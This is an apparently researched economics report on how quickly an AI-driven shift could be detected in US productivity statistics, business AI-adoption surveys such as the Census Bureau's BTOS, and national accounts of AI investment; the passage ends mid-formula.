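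Goto, Jacobs and van Norden (2025), in *Data-Driven Learning About Trend Productivity Growth*, found that large revisions to productivity data can arrive more than five years after the first release. Hindsight changed estimates of the trend more than these revisions did, because growth in later years showed whether an earlier rise had been lasting or temporary. For instance, the CBO first estimated underlying TFP growth in 2010 at 1.2%, then raised that estimate to about 3% in 2021, although official estimates of actual TFP growth in 2010 had been close to 3% throughout. The CBO had changed its view of how much of that growth was a temporary rebound from the recession.

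Edge and her co-authors place more emphasis on poor real-time data, which in their account were crucial in the late 1990s. Both accounts can be true, because the revisions of that period were unusually important. But if Goto and his co-authors are right about the general pattern, perfect statistics would shorten the detection delay only moderately, because observers would still have to wait for more years of growth.

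### The productivity J-curve

*The Productivity J-Curve* (Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson, 2021) explains how a useful technology could lower measured productivity at first. To benefit from a technology such as AI, companies must also invest in training, new processes and reorganisation. These investments have lasting value, but national accounts count the time workers spend on them as an input and miss much of what that time produces.

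Suppose an insurer has 100 employees who process 100,000 claims a year. It assigns five of them to spend two years redesigning its work around AI. The other 95 process 95,000 claims a year, so measured productivity falls by 5% in the first year and stays there in the second. In the third year the five return to claims, and the new process makes every employee 10% more productive. The company processes 110,000 claims, and measured productivity rises by 15.8%. If statisticians had counted the redesign as output, they would have recorded no change for two years and then a rise of 10%.

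For TFP, the error has two parts. If hours and measured capital stay constant, a simplified version of the argument gives:

measured TFP growth − true TFP growth = α·g_R − v·(g_U − g_Y)

Here U is unmeasured investment, R is the resulting stock of unmeasured capital, and Y is measured output. Each g is a growth rate, α is the share of income that the unmeasured capital earns, and v is the share of unmeasured investment in total output. The second term lowers measured growth while companies rapidly increase their unmeasured investment. The first term raises it when the capital helps produce ordinary goods and services, because statisticians, who cannot see the capital, attribute its contribution to TFP.

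Suppose α is 4% and v is 2%. Early on, unmeasured investment grows by 50% a year, the capital stock it builds by 10% and measured output by 2%. The error is 0.4 − 0.96 = −0.56, so the accounts understate TFP growth by 0.56 points. Later, growth in unmeasured investment slows to 2% a year, matching measured output, while the stock still grows by 10%. With α and v unchanged, the accounts now overstate TFP growth by 0.4 points. On a graph, the early dip and later rise look like a J.

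Brynjolfsson and his co-authors applied their method to computer hardware and software and estimated that the level of US TFP at the end of 2017 was 15.9% higher than official measures implied. That gap had accumulated over many years, so the effect on growth in any one year was much smaller.

The obvious objection is that a lag can explain away any absence of effect. Productivity can stay flat whether a technology is about to transform the economy or is useless, and its supporters can always say that the gains will come later. Economists study the delays of electricity and computers because both technologies eventually raised productivity, so these examples do not answer the objection. A fair test would also include technologies that inspired similar hopes but failed to raise productivity.

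The J-curve is easier to test than the general claim that gains take time. It implies that companies are spending heavily on reorganisation while measured productivity is weak, and that measured growth will later exceed true growth. Researchers can look for the spending in company records, or infer it when investors value firms at more than their measured assets, although a stock market bubble would also raise those values. If the spending is absent, or has peaked without a later rise in measured productivity, the J-curve explanation fails. For AI, how much of this spending the national accounts miss depends on how they treat AI investment.

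### How long noise hides a shift

Even with perfect measurement, noise would delay detection. By the earlier formula, a rise of δ points in a known trend reaches two standard errors after n = (2σ/δ)² years, where σ is the standard deviation of annual growth. The table gives illustrative results, rounded up to whole years.

| Rise in the trend (δ) | Years needed if σ = 1.1 | Years needed if σ = 1.5 |
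|---|---|---|
| 0.5 points | 20 | 36 |
| 1 point | 5 | 9 |
| 1.5 points | 3 | 4 |
| 3 points | 1 | 1 |

Both values of σ are plausible. The annual figures for 1990 to 2003 that Edge and her co-authors list, as published in 2004, have a standard deviation of about 1.3 points. Some of that variation comes from the acceleration itself, and measuring the periods before and after 1996 separately reduces the figure to 1.1. They describe the standard deviation since 1948 as about equal to the shifts of the 1970s and 1990s, which were roughly 1.5 points. When σ and δ are equal, the formula gives four years, close to the time economists took to accept the 1990s acceleration. The match is partly luck, since the formula ignores the data revisions that shaped opinion at the time.

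These waits are shorter than a cautious observer would need. At the end of each one, the observed rise is as likely to be below two standard errors as above, so the chance of detection is only about half. An observer who wanted an 80% chance of detecting a one-point rise, with σ at 1.5, would need about 18 years of data instead of 9. Observers also have to estimate the old trend, and if they do so from the previous 20 years, the nine-year wait in the table becomes 17 years. A three-point rise would still become clear within about two years.

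Business cycles add to the difficulty. Productivity growth usually falls in a recession and rises sharply at the start of a recovery, so several good years in a row may have one temporary cause. In 2000 the economist Robert Gordon attributed about half of the then-recent acceleration in productivity to the cycle. Quarterly data help little because they are much noisier than annual data. Kahn and Rich put the standard deviation of quarterly growth at nearly 4 percentage points at an annual rate. If quarterly errors are independent, averaging four quarters reduces that to about 2 points, no better than a single annual figure.

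### The Stanford Transformation Tracker

One response to noise is to watch many indicators and decide in advance what would count as unusual, as the Transformation Tracker does for the United States. It builds on a 2021 paper in which the economist William Nordhaus proposed tests for an "economic singularity", a point after which improvements in AI and information technology make growth rise rapidly. Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *Tracking the economic singularity* (2026) explains the method and gives readings for 12 indicators. The readings below are from 1 July 2026.

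| Evidence of transformation | Indicators |
|---|---|
| Strong | Capital's share of income; software and research as a share of business assets |
| Mild | Ten-year real interest rate; information equipment as a share of all equipment; software as a share of software and research; growth in electricity generation |
| Neutral | Growth in output, TFP, labour productivity and energy use; capital's share of the value of electronics, including suppliers; the highest such share in any industry |
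| Contradictory | None |

For each indicator, the researchers fit a straight-line trend to data that usually run from 1997 to 2019. Unlike the simple formula above, their method allows deviations from the trend to persist from one period to the next. They then simulate many histories in which the old pattern continues. To reflect uncertainty about the trend, they fit it again to each simulated history before projecting beyond 2019. They compare the actual one-year average with the simulated ones. A reading between the 80th and 95th percentiles counts as mild evidence of a transformation, one at or above the 95th counts as strong evidence, and one at or below the 20th counts as contradictory.

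If nothing had changed, about 20% of readings, or 2.4 out of 12, would still reach the 80th percentile by chance. In July, six did. This excess is weaker evidence of change than it appears, because the indicators are not independent. Three of them measure the share of software, research or information equipment in business capital, so one investment boom can raise all three.

The simulations hold the trend flat at its 2010 level instead of extending it, because the researchers want to count the persistence of older trends as evidence. An indicator that was already rising can therefore reach the top category without speeding up. This applies to both indicators with strong readings, capital's share of income and the share of software and research in business assets, which the lab describes as continuing their historical upward trends. These readings are consistent with a slow transformation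 that began before generative AI, but they are weak evidence that AI has recently changed the economy's course.

Growth in output, total factor productivity and labour productivity, the three indicators closest to the outcome, are all neutral. The lab sees "no decisive evidence of transformation at present". The readings make it unlikely that growth has already risen by several percentage points, but it could still have risen by half a point, which would be hard to distinguish from ordinary variation. The years from 1997 also include the boom that followed the computer revolution, so an AI boom of similar size might not look unusual.

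Interest rates could give an earlier signal, but only if investors recognise the change in time. People who expect to be much richer have less reason to save, so real rates should rise before the growth arrives. In the economic model of Edge and her colleagues, however, people learn about faster growth gradually from the data, and long-term rates also rise gradually, as they did in the late 1990s.

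The tracker also leaves out one of Nordhaus's six tests, a rise in productivity growth that standard accounts do not capture, because regular estimates are hard to find. The lab plans to add such a measure, but until then the tracker could miss the early, unmeasured phase of a J-curve.

### Productivity growth in 2026

US productivity growth has risen in recent years. In *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy*, a Federal Reserve staff paper, Carollo, Crane and colleagues (2026) judge that AI has had only a small effect on the overall figure so far. Their main reason is that most of the pickup came before generative AI had spread. They also note that most firms use AI lightly or not at all. They still consider large and lasting effects likely, and expect that productivity growth may increase further as companies learn to use the technology.

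Productivity has grown faster in the information sector, which includes publishing, broadcasting, telecommunications and data centres. Output per worker there grew by 13.70% in the year to the second quarter of 2026, compared with an average of 7.68% a year since 2010, according to FRED Blog's *Early signs of AI-driven productivity growth in the information sector* (2026). In the economy as a whole, it grew by 2.17%, compared with an average of 1.22%.

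The sector employs 1.8% of workers, but its output per worker is about four times the national figure, so it produces roughly 7% of output. Its extra 6 percentage points of growth would add about 0.4 points to growth in the whole economy, a little under half of the amount by which the economy's growth exceeded its average. This calculation is rough because inflation-adjusted output does not add up exactly across industries. If the 0.4-point gain lasted, confirming it from total productivity growth alone would take more than 50 years with σ at 1.5 and about 30 years with σ at 1.1.

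The sector's figures could therefore show an effect that is not visible in the national total, but they do not show what caused it. FRED Blog says only that early AI-driven gains seem possible. A single year can be exceptional, and the sector had grown quickly long before generative AI. Data centres also produce a lot with few employees, so building more of them raises output per worker even if AI has not made anyone better at their job. Similar gains in industries that use AI but do not sell or host it would be stronger evidence that AI was making work more productive.

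## How statistical agencies measure business use of AI

Businesses have to use AI before it can raise their productivity, so a survey of use could show a transition beginning years before the productivity figures do. These surveys are also quick, because managers can answer without waiting for the firm's accounts. But the results depend heavily on how the question is worded. The US Census Bureau, which runs the main American survey, changed its wording twice within a year.

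### The Business Trends and Outlook Survey

The Census Bureau has asked about AI since September 2023 in its Business Trends and Outlook Survey (BTOS), the successor to a survey that tracked small firms during the pandemic. According to its *Business Trends and Outlook Survey Methodology* (2026), the Bureau each year draws a sample of about 1.2 million employers from most of the economy outside farming and government, and divides it into six panels of about 200,000. A different panel receives the questionnaire every two weeks, so each business receives it once every 12 weeks. After a year the Bureau replaces the whole sample.

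*Census Bureau's Business Trends and Outlook Survey (BTOS)* (Boettcher, 2024) reports a publication delay of only two weeks. For example, the Bureau asked businesses between 5 and 18 October 2026 about the two weeks ending 4 October, and published the results on 22 October. The first GDP estimate takes about twice as long. The Bureau saves time by ignoring late replies and publishing answers without the usual editing.

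The sample is large enough to show changes quickly. About 20,000 businesses replied to each round in late 2025, according to Allen (2026), *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy*, a Federal Reserve staff note. If they were a simple random sample, an estimate of 20% would have a standard error of about 0.3 percentage points. Measured use rose by about 0.3 points every two weeks between November 2025 and October 2026. At that pace, the difference between two estimates exceeds twice its standard error after three rounds, or six weeks. By the same test, it takes at least five years to confirm a one-point rise in productivity growth.

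Businesses that don't reply are a bigger problem than sampling error. The survey is voluntary, and its response rate averaged about 16% in the first months that it included questions about AI (Bonney, Breaux and colleagues, 2024, *Tracking Firm Use of AI in Real Time*). By the winter of 2025–26, the rate was around 10%. The Bureau weights the replies to match the sample by state, sector and size, but if firms that use AI are more willing to reply, the weights cannot correct for that. If AI users were one and a half times as likely to reply as other firms, a true share of 13% would appear as 18%. A constant bias would distort the estimated level of use more than the direction of change.

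The headline figure also gives a café with three employees the same weight as a bank with 100,000. In the figures Allen uses, firms with at least 250 employees make up 0.9% of US firms but employ 56% of workers. If none of these firms used AI and then all of them started in the same fortnight, the headline share would rise by less than one percentage point. The Bureau publishes separate figures by firm size, which an observer looking for an abrupt change would also need to watch.

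### The series since 2023

| Date of reading | Question asked about | Share of businesses using AI |
|---|---|---|
| September 2023 | Producing goods or services | 3.7% |
| February 2024 | Producing goods or services | 5.4% |
| Autumn 2025 | Producing goods or services | About 10% |
| November 2025 | Any business function | 17.3% |
| Early May 2026 | Any business function | 19.8% |
| Early October 2026 | Any business function | 24.6% |

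Business use of AI was concentrated in a few industries from the start. The Census Bureau's *Only 3.8% of Businesses Use AI to Produce Goods and Services* (2023) reported that 13.8% of information-sector businesses used AI in an early survey round. Its *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026), using the broader question, reports 39.7% for that sector and around 14% for retail in May 2026. Between December 2025 and May 2026, use rose among firms with at least 20 employees but did not change significantly among smaller ones.

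The October 2026 figure comes from *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks*, a tabulation of the Bureau's data by the consultancy Kent Applied. It implies that adoption sped up during 2026, rising about 2.5 points in the roughly five months before the May reading and almost 5 points in a similar period after it. However, the Bureau brought in a new sample at the end of July, and some of the apparent acceleration could come from the change of respondents.

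A new sample may also explain a false alarm about falling AI use. In September 2025 the investment firm Apollo Global Management published a chart showing that AI use among firms with at least 250 employees had fallen from about 14% to 12%. A year later, Willison (2026) pointed out in *The U.S. Census Bureau and “Super Intelligence”* that the decline began in July 2025, when the Bureau replaced its sample, and that only about 2% of replies, or some 440 per round, come from firms of that size. The decline did not last. Under the broader question, use in these firms rose from about 30% in February 2026 to 40.7% in October.

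### The change of November 2025

Until the autumn of 2025, the Bureau asked whether a business had used AI in the last two weeks "in producing goods or services". It chose this narrow phrase to capture significant uses and leave out incidental ones. A plumber who used a chatbot to write to customers could truthfully answer "no". From 17 November 2025, the question covered AI use "in any of its business functions", which includes writing to customers.

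The measured share rose from about 10% to 17.3%, or roughly 7.3 points. The two readings are eight weeks apart because the federal shutdown stopped three rounds of the survey. In *Business AI adoption accelerated before the survey changed*, Poleg fits a line to the old series and finds growth of 4.4 points a year from August 2024. If that trend continued, adoption grew 0.7 points in the eight weeks, and the new wording accounts for the remaining 6.6 points or so, about 90% of the increase.

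Adoption could have grown faster during the gap, when a separate survey of workers recorded its strongest quarterly growth. But even at three times the earlier trend, growth would have added only 2 points, and the new definition would still account for nearly three quarters of the jump. The Bureau also launched a long set of extra AI questions in the same round, which could have affected some answers. The sample was the same before and after.

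The effect varied too much between industries for a single multiplier to join the two series. Allen found that measured use rose 47% in professional services and 159% in manufacturing. This makes sense if manufacturers use AI more in their offices than on the production line. Multiplying every old figure by the national ratio of 1.7 would overstate past use in professional services and understate it in manufacturing.

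### "Super Intelligence or SI"

The question's wording changed again on 19 October 2026 and now asks about the use of "Super Intelligence or SI", with a note in brackets that this is the new name for AI. The Bureau attributes the change to Executive Order 14434, in which President Trump directed federal agencies in September 2026 to adopt the new term. Compared with the November 2025 wording that Willison quotes, the list of examples omits "machine learning" and "voice recognition" and adds "SI-powered forecasting or pricing" and "virtual SI agents".

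In the last round under the old name, 24.6% of businesses answered "yes". After the change, 13.9% said they did not know whether they used AI, according to IBTimes UK's *More US Businesses Say They 'Do Not Know' Whether They Use AI* (2026). Allen put that share at 10–11% for the last four rounds of 2025. IBTimes UK notes that nobody has established a link between the rise and the new name. The two figures are almost a year apart. In that time, the Bureau replaced its sample, and software companies built AI into more ordinary products, which makes it harder for managers to know whether their business uses it.

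A rise in "do not know" answers matters because the Bureau includes them in the total when it calculates the share of users. If the new name led 3% of businesses to switch from "yes" to "do not know", measured use would fall by 3 percentage points, canceling more than four months of growth at the previous year's pace. If the same businesses had switched from "no", measured use would not change.

### What businesses expect

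The Bureau also asks each business whether it expects to use AI in the next six months, which is the closest the survey comes to a leading indicator. There are now enough past answers to compare with actual use. *AI Expectations and Outcomes* (2026), a working paper that BEA's *Evaluating Predictions of AI Use and Actual Use* attributes to Tina Highfill and Jon Samuels, finds that adoption was at first slower than businesses expected, then briefly faster, and recently close to expectations.

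TechInformed reports some of the paper's figures. In the third quarter of 2023, businesses expected the share using AI to grow by over a quarter in six months, but it grew by 14%. In the last quarter of 2025, just over 20% expected to be using AI within six months, and about 21% were. More recently, businesses' answers in April 2026 implied a share of about 22% by the autumn, but the share in early October was 24.6%.

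Businesses' past forecasts of their AI use give little reason to expect six months' notice of an abrupt transition. The forecasts were most accurate when adoption changed at a steady rate, and they were too low in the period of faster growth, when a warning would have been most useful.

### Use, tasks and jobs

A yes/no question doesn't distinguish a firm that has handed most of its paperwork to AI from one whose owner occasionally uses it to summarise a document, so the Bureau has twice added a longer set of questions. It asked the second set from November 2025 to February 2026, and *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (Bonney, Breaux and colleagues, 2026) analyses about 117,000 replies.

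Of the firms that used AI, 57% used it in no more than three of the 15 business functions listed. Sales and marketing was the most common, at 52% of these firms, followed by strategy and business development at 45% and information technology at 41%. Workers used AI for their own tasks in 23% of all firms, but only 18% of firms reported using it in a business function. Some workers had therefore started using AI without a decision by the firm, and a manager who answers the survey for the whole business may not know about it.

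According to *AI and Employment* (Tabarrok, 2026), 2.8% of firms using AI in the winter of 2023–24 said AI had increased their total employment over the previous six months, and 2.6% said AI had reduced it. Two years later, the figures were 2.3% and 2.0%. Tabarrok concludes that the overwhelming majority of firms using AI do not yet report any effect on employment.

The percentages fell partly because the definition of a user changed. About 5% of firms used AI in the first period and 18% in the second, when a broader question also counted lighter users. The share of all firms reporting that AI had cut jobs rose from about 0.13% to 0.36%. That share is still tiny, and the change of definition makes the comparison rough, but it shows that job losses can spread through the economy while the percentage of AI users reporting them falls.

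If extensive automation began in a few firms, the headline adoption rate would not distinguish them from other AI users. In about a tenth of the firms using AI, it had performed a task that an employee used to do. Among that tenth, the share in which AI had taken over "a large number" of tasks rose from 2.4% to 7.1% in two years. Combined with the adoption rate, the latest percentages imply that AI had taken over a large number of tasks in about one in 700 of all firms.

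Firms' own forecasts about jobs were poor. *The Impact of AI on the Workforce*, by Bonney, Breaux and colleagues, reports that in the first set of answers, about 5% of firms using AI reported a change in headcount and about 12% expected one in the near future. Two years later, 4.3% reported a change.

The extra questions are also relevant to the productivity J-curve, in which firms spend heavily on reorganising before they see gains. Tabarrok reports that 64% of adopters had made no changes to the business to use AI, while 15% had trained existing staff and 15% had built new workflows. Large unmeasured investment in reorganisation could still be under way in a minority of firms, but it was not typical of AI users that winter. The firms that had gone further may deserve closer attention. In *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion*, firms that used AI in more functions and invested more in their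 operations were more likely to report job cuts, whereas workers' use of AI for individual tasks had no significant link to cuts after accounting for those differences. This is a correlation at one point in time, so it does not establish that wider use caused the cuts.

### Why surveys give different figures

In late 2025 and early 2026, a reader could find estimates of American AI use at work ranging from 18% to 78%.

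| Survey | Who answers | What the percentage measures | Date | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BTOS | Businesses | Firms using AI | December 2025 | 18% |
| BTOS, employment-weighted | Businesses | Workers whose firm uses AI | Winter 2025–26 | 32% |
| Real-Time Population Survey | Individuals | Workers using generative AI in their job | November 2025 | 41% |
| Gallup | Workers | Workers using AI at least a few times a year | Early 2026 | 50% |
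| Household Trends and Outlook Pulse Survey | Workers | Workers who have used AI for any of 11 tasks | March 2026 | 55% |
| Survey of Business Uncertainty | Executives | Workers whose firm uses AI | November 2025 | 78% |

An employment-weighted figure counts each firm in proportion to its number of employees. If one firm with 90 employees uses AI and nine firms with 10 employees each do not, the firm-weighted rate is 10% and the employment-weighted rate is 50%. The rate in a survey of workers could be anywhere from almost zero to 50%, depending on how many people in the large firm use AI.

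Allen thinks the spread comes mainly from differences in sampling and in what each survey counts. The executive survey, run by the Federal Reserve Bank of Atlanta, draws 27% of its replies from firms with at least 250 employees, compared with 2% in BTOS, and larger firms use AI more. But weighting BTOS by employment closes only 14 points of the 60-point gap between the surveys. It raises the BTOS estimate from 18% to 32%, while the executive survey's estimate is 78%. The Bureau's researchers published the weighted figure after Allen's note.

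The other causes Allen lists must therefore matter more than the note suggests. The Atlanta Fed gave executives a list of seven technologies, including robotics and data processing with machine learning. A list can remind people of uses that a general question would not. When the Atlanta Fed counted only large language models, its estimate fell to 54%. Executives may also know more about their firms than whoever receives the Bureau's email, or feel pressure to report that they use AI. Ignorance alone cannot explain the difference, because even if every firm that answered "do not know" in late 2025 had been using AI, the firm-weighted BTOS figure would have been below 30%.

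The worker surveys agree much more closely on daily use. In the Census Bureau's household survey, 55% of workers had used AI on the job. The Bureau's *About a Third of Workers Who Used AI in the Last Week* (2026) reports that 24% of those users had used it every day in the last week, which is about 13% of all workers. The Common Sense's *Half Of US Workers Now Use AI At Work* (2026) reports 12% from the Real-Time Population Survey and 13% from Gallup. A question about daily use leaves less room for interpretation than one about whether a person "uses AI".

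The household survey also asked how much longer the work would have taken without AI. Of those who had used it in the last week, 25% said less than an hour, 31% one to two hours, 15% three to four hours and 15% more than four. If the last group saved six hours on average, the average saving is about 2 hours per weekly user, or 2% of all working time on a 38-hour week. These are workers' own guesses, and they are hard to reconcile with executives' reports. *Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026) presents a survey of nearly 6,000 executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia, nine in ten of whom saw no effect on employment or productivity at their firm over the previous three years. Both groups could be right if workers used most of the time they saved for something other than extra output.

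The household survey is much slower than the business survey. The Bureau collected one round in June 2025 and released it ten months later, in April 2026 (Census Bureau's *New Data Released From Household Trends and Outlook Pulse Survey* (2026)). Private records can be quicker, and they give another figure. In data from the payments company Ramp, more than half of businesses were paying for AI in September 2026 (FRED Blog's *Which businesses are using AI technology?* (2026)).

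### Official surveys in Europe, Britain and Canada

Eurostat, the European Union's statistical office, asks enterprises once a year whether they use any of several named AI technologies, such as text mining, image recognition and machine learning. It found that 13.5% did in 2024 and 20% in 2025. National agencies collect the answers mostly in the first half of the year, and Eurostat publishes them around the end of the year, so a change that began in the summer could take about 18 months to appear. Eurostat's headline figure also leaves out enterprises with fewer than ten employees. In the United States, 57% of firms have fewer than five, so the American figure of 18% at the end of 2025 is not directly comparable with the European 20%.

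Britain's Office for National Statistics takes an approach closer to the American one. It asks about AI in its regular Business Insights and Conditions Survey, lets businesses choose from a list of uses, and publishes results a few weeks after collection. The share of businesses using AI in at least one of these ways rose from about 9% in September 2023 to about 23% two years later. On the narrower American question, the share rose from 3.7% to about 10% over the same period. Both shares grew to roughly two and a half times their starting level, but the British one was more than twice the American one at both dates. Some of that gap may be real, but the list of uses probably accounts for part of it.

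Statistics Canada has used nearly the same phrase as the original American question, "producing goods or delivering services", but asks about the last 12 months rather than the last two weeks. It reported that 6.1% of businesses used AI in this way in the second quarter of 2024 and 12.2% a year later. A firm that tried AI once and gave it up would count as a user for up to a year in Canada but would drop out of the American figure within weeks. The longer period makes the Canadian measure steadier but slower to show a drop in use.

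Researchers have linked Statistics Denmark's surveys of firms and workers to administrative registers of who employs whom. This lets them check what managers say about jobs against what happened to a firm's staff after it adopted AI.

### Updating the question or keeping the series

Agencies need to update their survey questions as firms' use of AI changes, or they will eventually measure the wrong thing. By 2025 many firms were using AI to write, search and summarise, and the phrase "producing goods or services" covered these uses poorly. Even the broader question will become less informative as adoption approaches 100%, because the share of firms using AI must level off even if they hand over more of their work to it each month. Already, 50–60% of very large firms in information, finance and professional services report using AI.

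But each change also leaves observers with less comparable history for recognising something unusual. The break in November 2025 ended a two-year series, and analysts who average six rounds, as Willison does, had to wait until February 2026 for their first comparable figure. If the new name has affected the answers, the replacement series lasted only eleven months. A real acceleration at the time of either change would have been hard to distinguish from the effect of the wording.

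An agency can reduce this problem by asking both versions of the question at once. The Bureau's panels are large enough for it to send the old wording to a random half of one panel and the new wording to the other half. With 10,000 replies to each, it could measure the effect of the November 2025 change to within about one percentage point in a single round. It would then know how far to adjust the national series, although estimates for individual industries would need several rounds.

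Better questions also take time to test and to answer. The White House's Office of Management and Budget approved the second set of AI questions in May 2025 on condition that the Census Bureau first test them on respondents, according to the Bureau's *Non-Substantive Change Request*. The results came out eleven months later, in April 2026. In its *Business Trends and Outlook Survey* (2025), the Bureau estimated that the longer questionnaire would take businesses about 20 minutes, which is a lot to ask when nine in ten already don't reply.

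The Bureau now plans to ask some of these questions in every round. Learn Laws' *Census Bureau Seeks Public Input on Expanded Business Survey* (2026) describes a proposal to add questions on generative AI and on AI's effects on total employment and new employees. Only businesses that report using AI would see them, which limits the burden but also means that a firm confused by the term "Super Intelligence" could answer "do not know" and never be asked about jobs.

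## How national accounts measure AI investment

National accounts, the official records from which statisticians calculate GDP, measure spending on AI rather than the number of users, which surveys count. Much of that spending so far has gone into building data centres. Van Nieuwerburgh (2026), in *Financing the AI Buildout*, estimates that the planned US buildout would require investment averaging 3.6% of GDP a year from 2025 to 2032, a larger share of the economy than the railway or electrification booms. This spending reflects what companies expect from AI, but it is not evidence that AI has changed how anyone works. Statisticians also record some of it quickly and some of it late, or under headings that do not mention AI.

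### One data centre in the accounts

Statisticians can calculate GDP by adding up final spending and subtracting imports:

GDP = C + I + G + X − M

Here C is household consumption, I is investment, G is government spending, X is exports and M is imports. Van Nieuwerburgh puts the cost of a 200-megawatt AI campus at about $8.2 billion, two thirds of it for IT equipment. The example below adds $0.3 billion for software and assumes an illustrative import share for each part.

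| Part of the campus | Investment ($bn) | Of which imported ($bn) | Added to GDP ($bn) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips, servers and networking | 5.5 | 5.0 | 0.5 |
| Building | 1.7 | 0 | 1.7 |
| Power equipment | 1.0 | 0.3 | 0.7 |
| Software | 0.3 | 0 | 0.3 |
| Total | 8.5 | 5.3 | 3.2 |

Investment rises by $8.5 billion and imports by $5.3 billion, so GDP rises by $3.2 billion. Statisticians subtract the imports because GDP measures production inside the country and the investment figure includes the foreign-made chips. Buying chips from Taiwan therefore leaves US GDP unchanged. GDP is a poor guide to how much AI capacity a country is building, because the campus would have added the full $8.5 billion, with the same computing power, if American suppliers had made everything.

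Furman (2026), in *The AI Boom's Two Engines*, simulated the AI buildout with the Federal Reserve's model of the US economy and found that it had raised GDP by only about 0.3%, mainly because companies import most of the equipment. Including the accompanying rise in share prices, which encourages people to spend, doubled the effect to 0.6%. The simulation excludes any productivity gains from AI.

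Once the campus opens, its owner sells computing or AI services, and their place in the accounts depends on the buyer. If a household pays $240 a year for a chatbot, consumption rises by $240. If a foreign customer pays, exports rise. If an American insurer pays $1 million, statisticians treat the service as an intermediate input, like the insurer's electricity, and leave it out of final spending because the price of insurance already includes it. Ignoring the AI company's own purchases, its value added (sales minus purchases from other firms) rises by $1 million and the insurer's falls by $1 million. GDP changes only if the insurer then produces more, and any gain appears under insurance. When a developer uses its own model, there is no sale to record.

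In *Artificial Intelligence and the US Economy*, Carpinelli, Natoli and Taboga (2026) calculate that services from new data centres could soon add about as much to GDP as the investment has, assuming operators keep the centres as busy as existing ones and can charge similar prices. If they are right, total GDP could look much the same in the investment and service phases, although customers use the new centres only in the service phase.

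GDP is also "gross", meaning statisticians do not deduct wear on equipment. If the campus's $5.5 billion of equipment lasts five years, its owner must spend about $1.1 billion a year to keep the same capacity, and all of that counts as investment. High AI investment could therefore continue for years after capacity had stopped growing.

### Why AI has no line of its own

The US national accounts have no line for AI, as Highfill and Samuels (2026) note in *Early Estimates of the Impact of AI Within BEA’s Industry Economic Accounts*. The accounts classify spending by type of product, so AI chips fall under computers, models under software or research, and data centres under structures. Company reports do not supply the missing figures. According to Carpinelli and her co-authors, the large cloud companies do not formally separate AI revenue from other cloud revenue, and developers such as OpenAI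 and Anthropic were privately held and did not have to publish their finances.

Highfill and Samuels of BEA tried to find AI's effects indirectly. They compared the quarter of industries that used AI most with the rest, before and after 2021, on 38 measures of growth, productivity and employment. Their main analysis suggests that AI raised productivity and saved inputs, but the results were weaker when they changed the assumed starting date. The data end in 2023, which leaves only two years after 2021. With 38 measures, testing each at the usual 5% level would produce about two false positives on average even if AI had no effect. The study is better evidence of the existing accounts' limited ability to isolate AI's effects than of the effects themselves.

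#### The 2025 System of National Accounts

The System of National Accounts is the international standard for calculating GDP. The 2008 version, which most countries still follow, counts software and research as investment but does not mention AI. The UN Statistical Commission adopted a new version in March 2025, with an international target for countries to switch around 2029 or 2030. Until then, statistics on AI investment will mostly come from projects outside the main accounts.

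Coyle and Poquiz explain that the new rulebook makes AI a distinct type of software. Software already counts as investment, so this change gives AI a separate line but does not by itself raise GDP. The new treatment of data does raise GDP. If a company spends $10 million assembling training data for its own use, statisticians will count the result as an asset worth roughly that cost, instead of mostly as an ordinary expense. Unless agencies also recalculate earlier years, the switch will create a break in the series that observers could mistake for faster growth.

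Even then, the AI line will cover only software. Chips, servers and buildings, which make up most of the cost of a data centre, will stay in their present categories. Valuing data at cost also suffers from what Coyle and Poquiz call a circularity, in which better models make the same data more valuable but its recorded cost does not change.

#### Britain's thematic account

Britain's Office for National Statistics (ONS) plans to measure AI without waiting for the new rulebook. ONS's *Measuring artificial intelligence in the UK economy using a thematic account*, last revised in September 2026, proposes a thematic account, a set of tables that regroups national accounts data around one subject while keeping to the same principles. ONS has defined the scope and chosen product categories that it considers relevant to AI, giving its reasons for each. It has not yet built the account, and it says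 that AI's impact is hard to isolate for now because existing statistics lack detail.

The hardest step will be deciding how much of each category is AI. If a category produced £50 billion a year, an AI share of 5% would give £2.5 billion and a share of 15% would give £7.5 billion. ONS also lists residency and economic ownership as problems. A British firm may use a model that an American company owns and runs on servers in Ireland, so statisticians must decide which country produced the service and which one owns the asset.

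In the meantime, analysts rely on broad categories. Reuters' *AI boom is starting to show in UK economy's performance* (2026) reports that the information and communications sector contributed almost half of Britain's 0.4% growth in the second quarter of 2026, and that investment in computer hardware surged. Much of the work in that sector is unrelated to AI. A new ONS estimate of investment in digital infrastructure is more closely related to AI but covers an earlier period. City AM's *Digital investment nearly doubles since 2019 yet AI’s growth contributions questioned* reports that this investment rose from £6.3 billion in 2019 to about £11.6 billion in 2024.

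### What Federal Reserve staff found in public data

On 17 July 2026, Federal Reserve staff published *The AI Buildout and the Economy* (Soto, Thieu and Allen, 2026), which uses indicators that anyone can download to show how much an observer can learn without an official AI line. The figures below come from the note's data tables. The last column gives the time between the end of the period measured and the note's publication.

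| Indicator | Latest figure | Change over a year | Age on 17 July |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capital spending by major technology firms | $156bn in January–March | +97% | 15 weeks |
| Investment in computers and related equipment | $384bn at an annual rate, January–March | +72% | 15 weeks |
| Data centre construction | $59bn at an annual rate, May | +23% | 7 weeks |
| US production of semiconductors and other components | Index of 188, May | +14% | 7 weeks |

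The more recent figures cover smaller or slower-growing parts of the boom. Monthly data showed construction spending growing 23%, but spending on the equipment that goes inside the buildings had grown three times as fast and was more than six times as large. Soto and his co-authors still consider construction a leading indicator, because companies put up a building before they fill it with computers.

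Each series also includes spending unrelated to AI. Amazon is consistently the largest spender in the first row, but servers and networking equipment made up only about a third of its property and equipment at the end of 2025, because it also owns warehouses. Company totals also include spending abroad. But they can understate AI investment, because companies increasingly lease data centres that other investors own, as Van Nieuwerburgh describes.

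One way to estimate AI-related investment is to assume that, without AI, spending would have followed its earlier trend. Investment in computers averaged about $160 billion in 2022. If it would have stayed at that level without AI, the AI-related part in early 2026 would be $224 billion at an annual rate. If it would have grown by 5% a year, the AI-related part would be about $193 billion. The gap between the two estimates will widen each year, and Soto and his co-authors warn that the method becomes less reliable over time.

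They also estimated how much these categories added to GDP growth. To allow for imports, they subtracted the net trade in computers and parts. Some imported computers go to households, so they reduced the trade figures using the share

w = capital goods / (capital goods + consumer goods)

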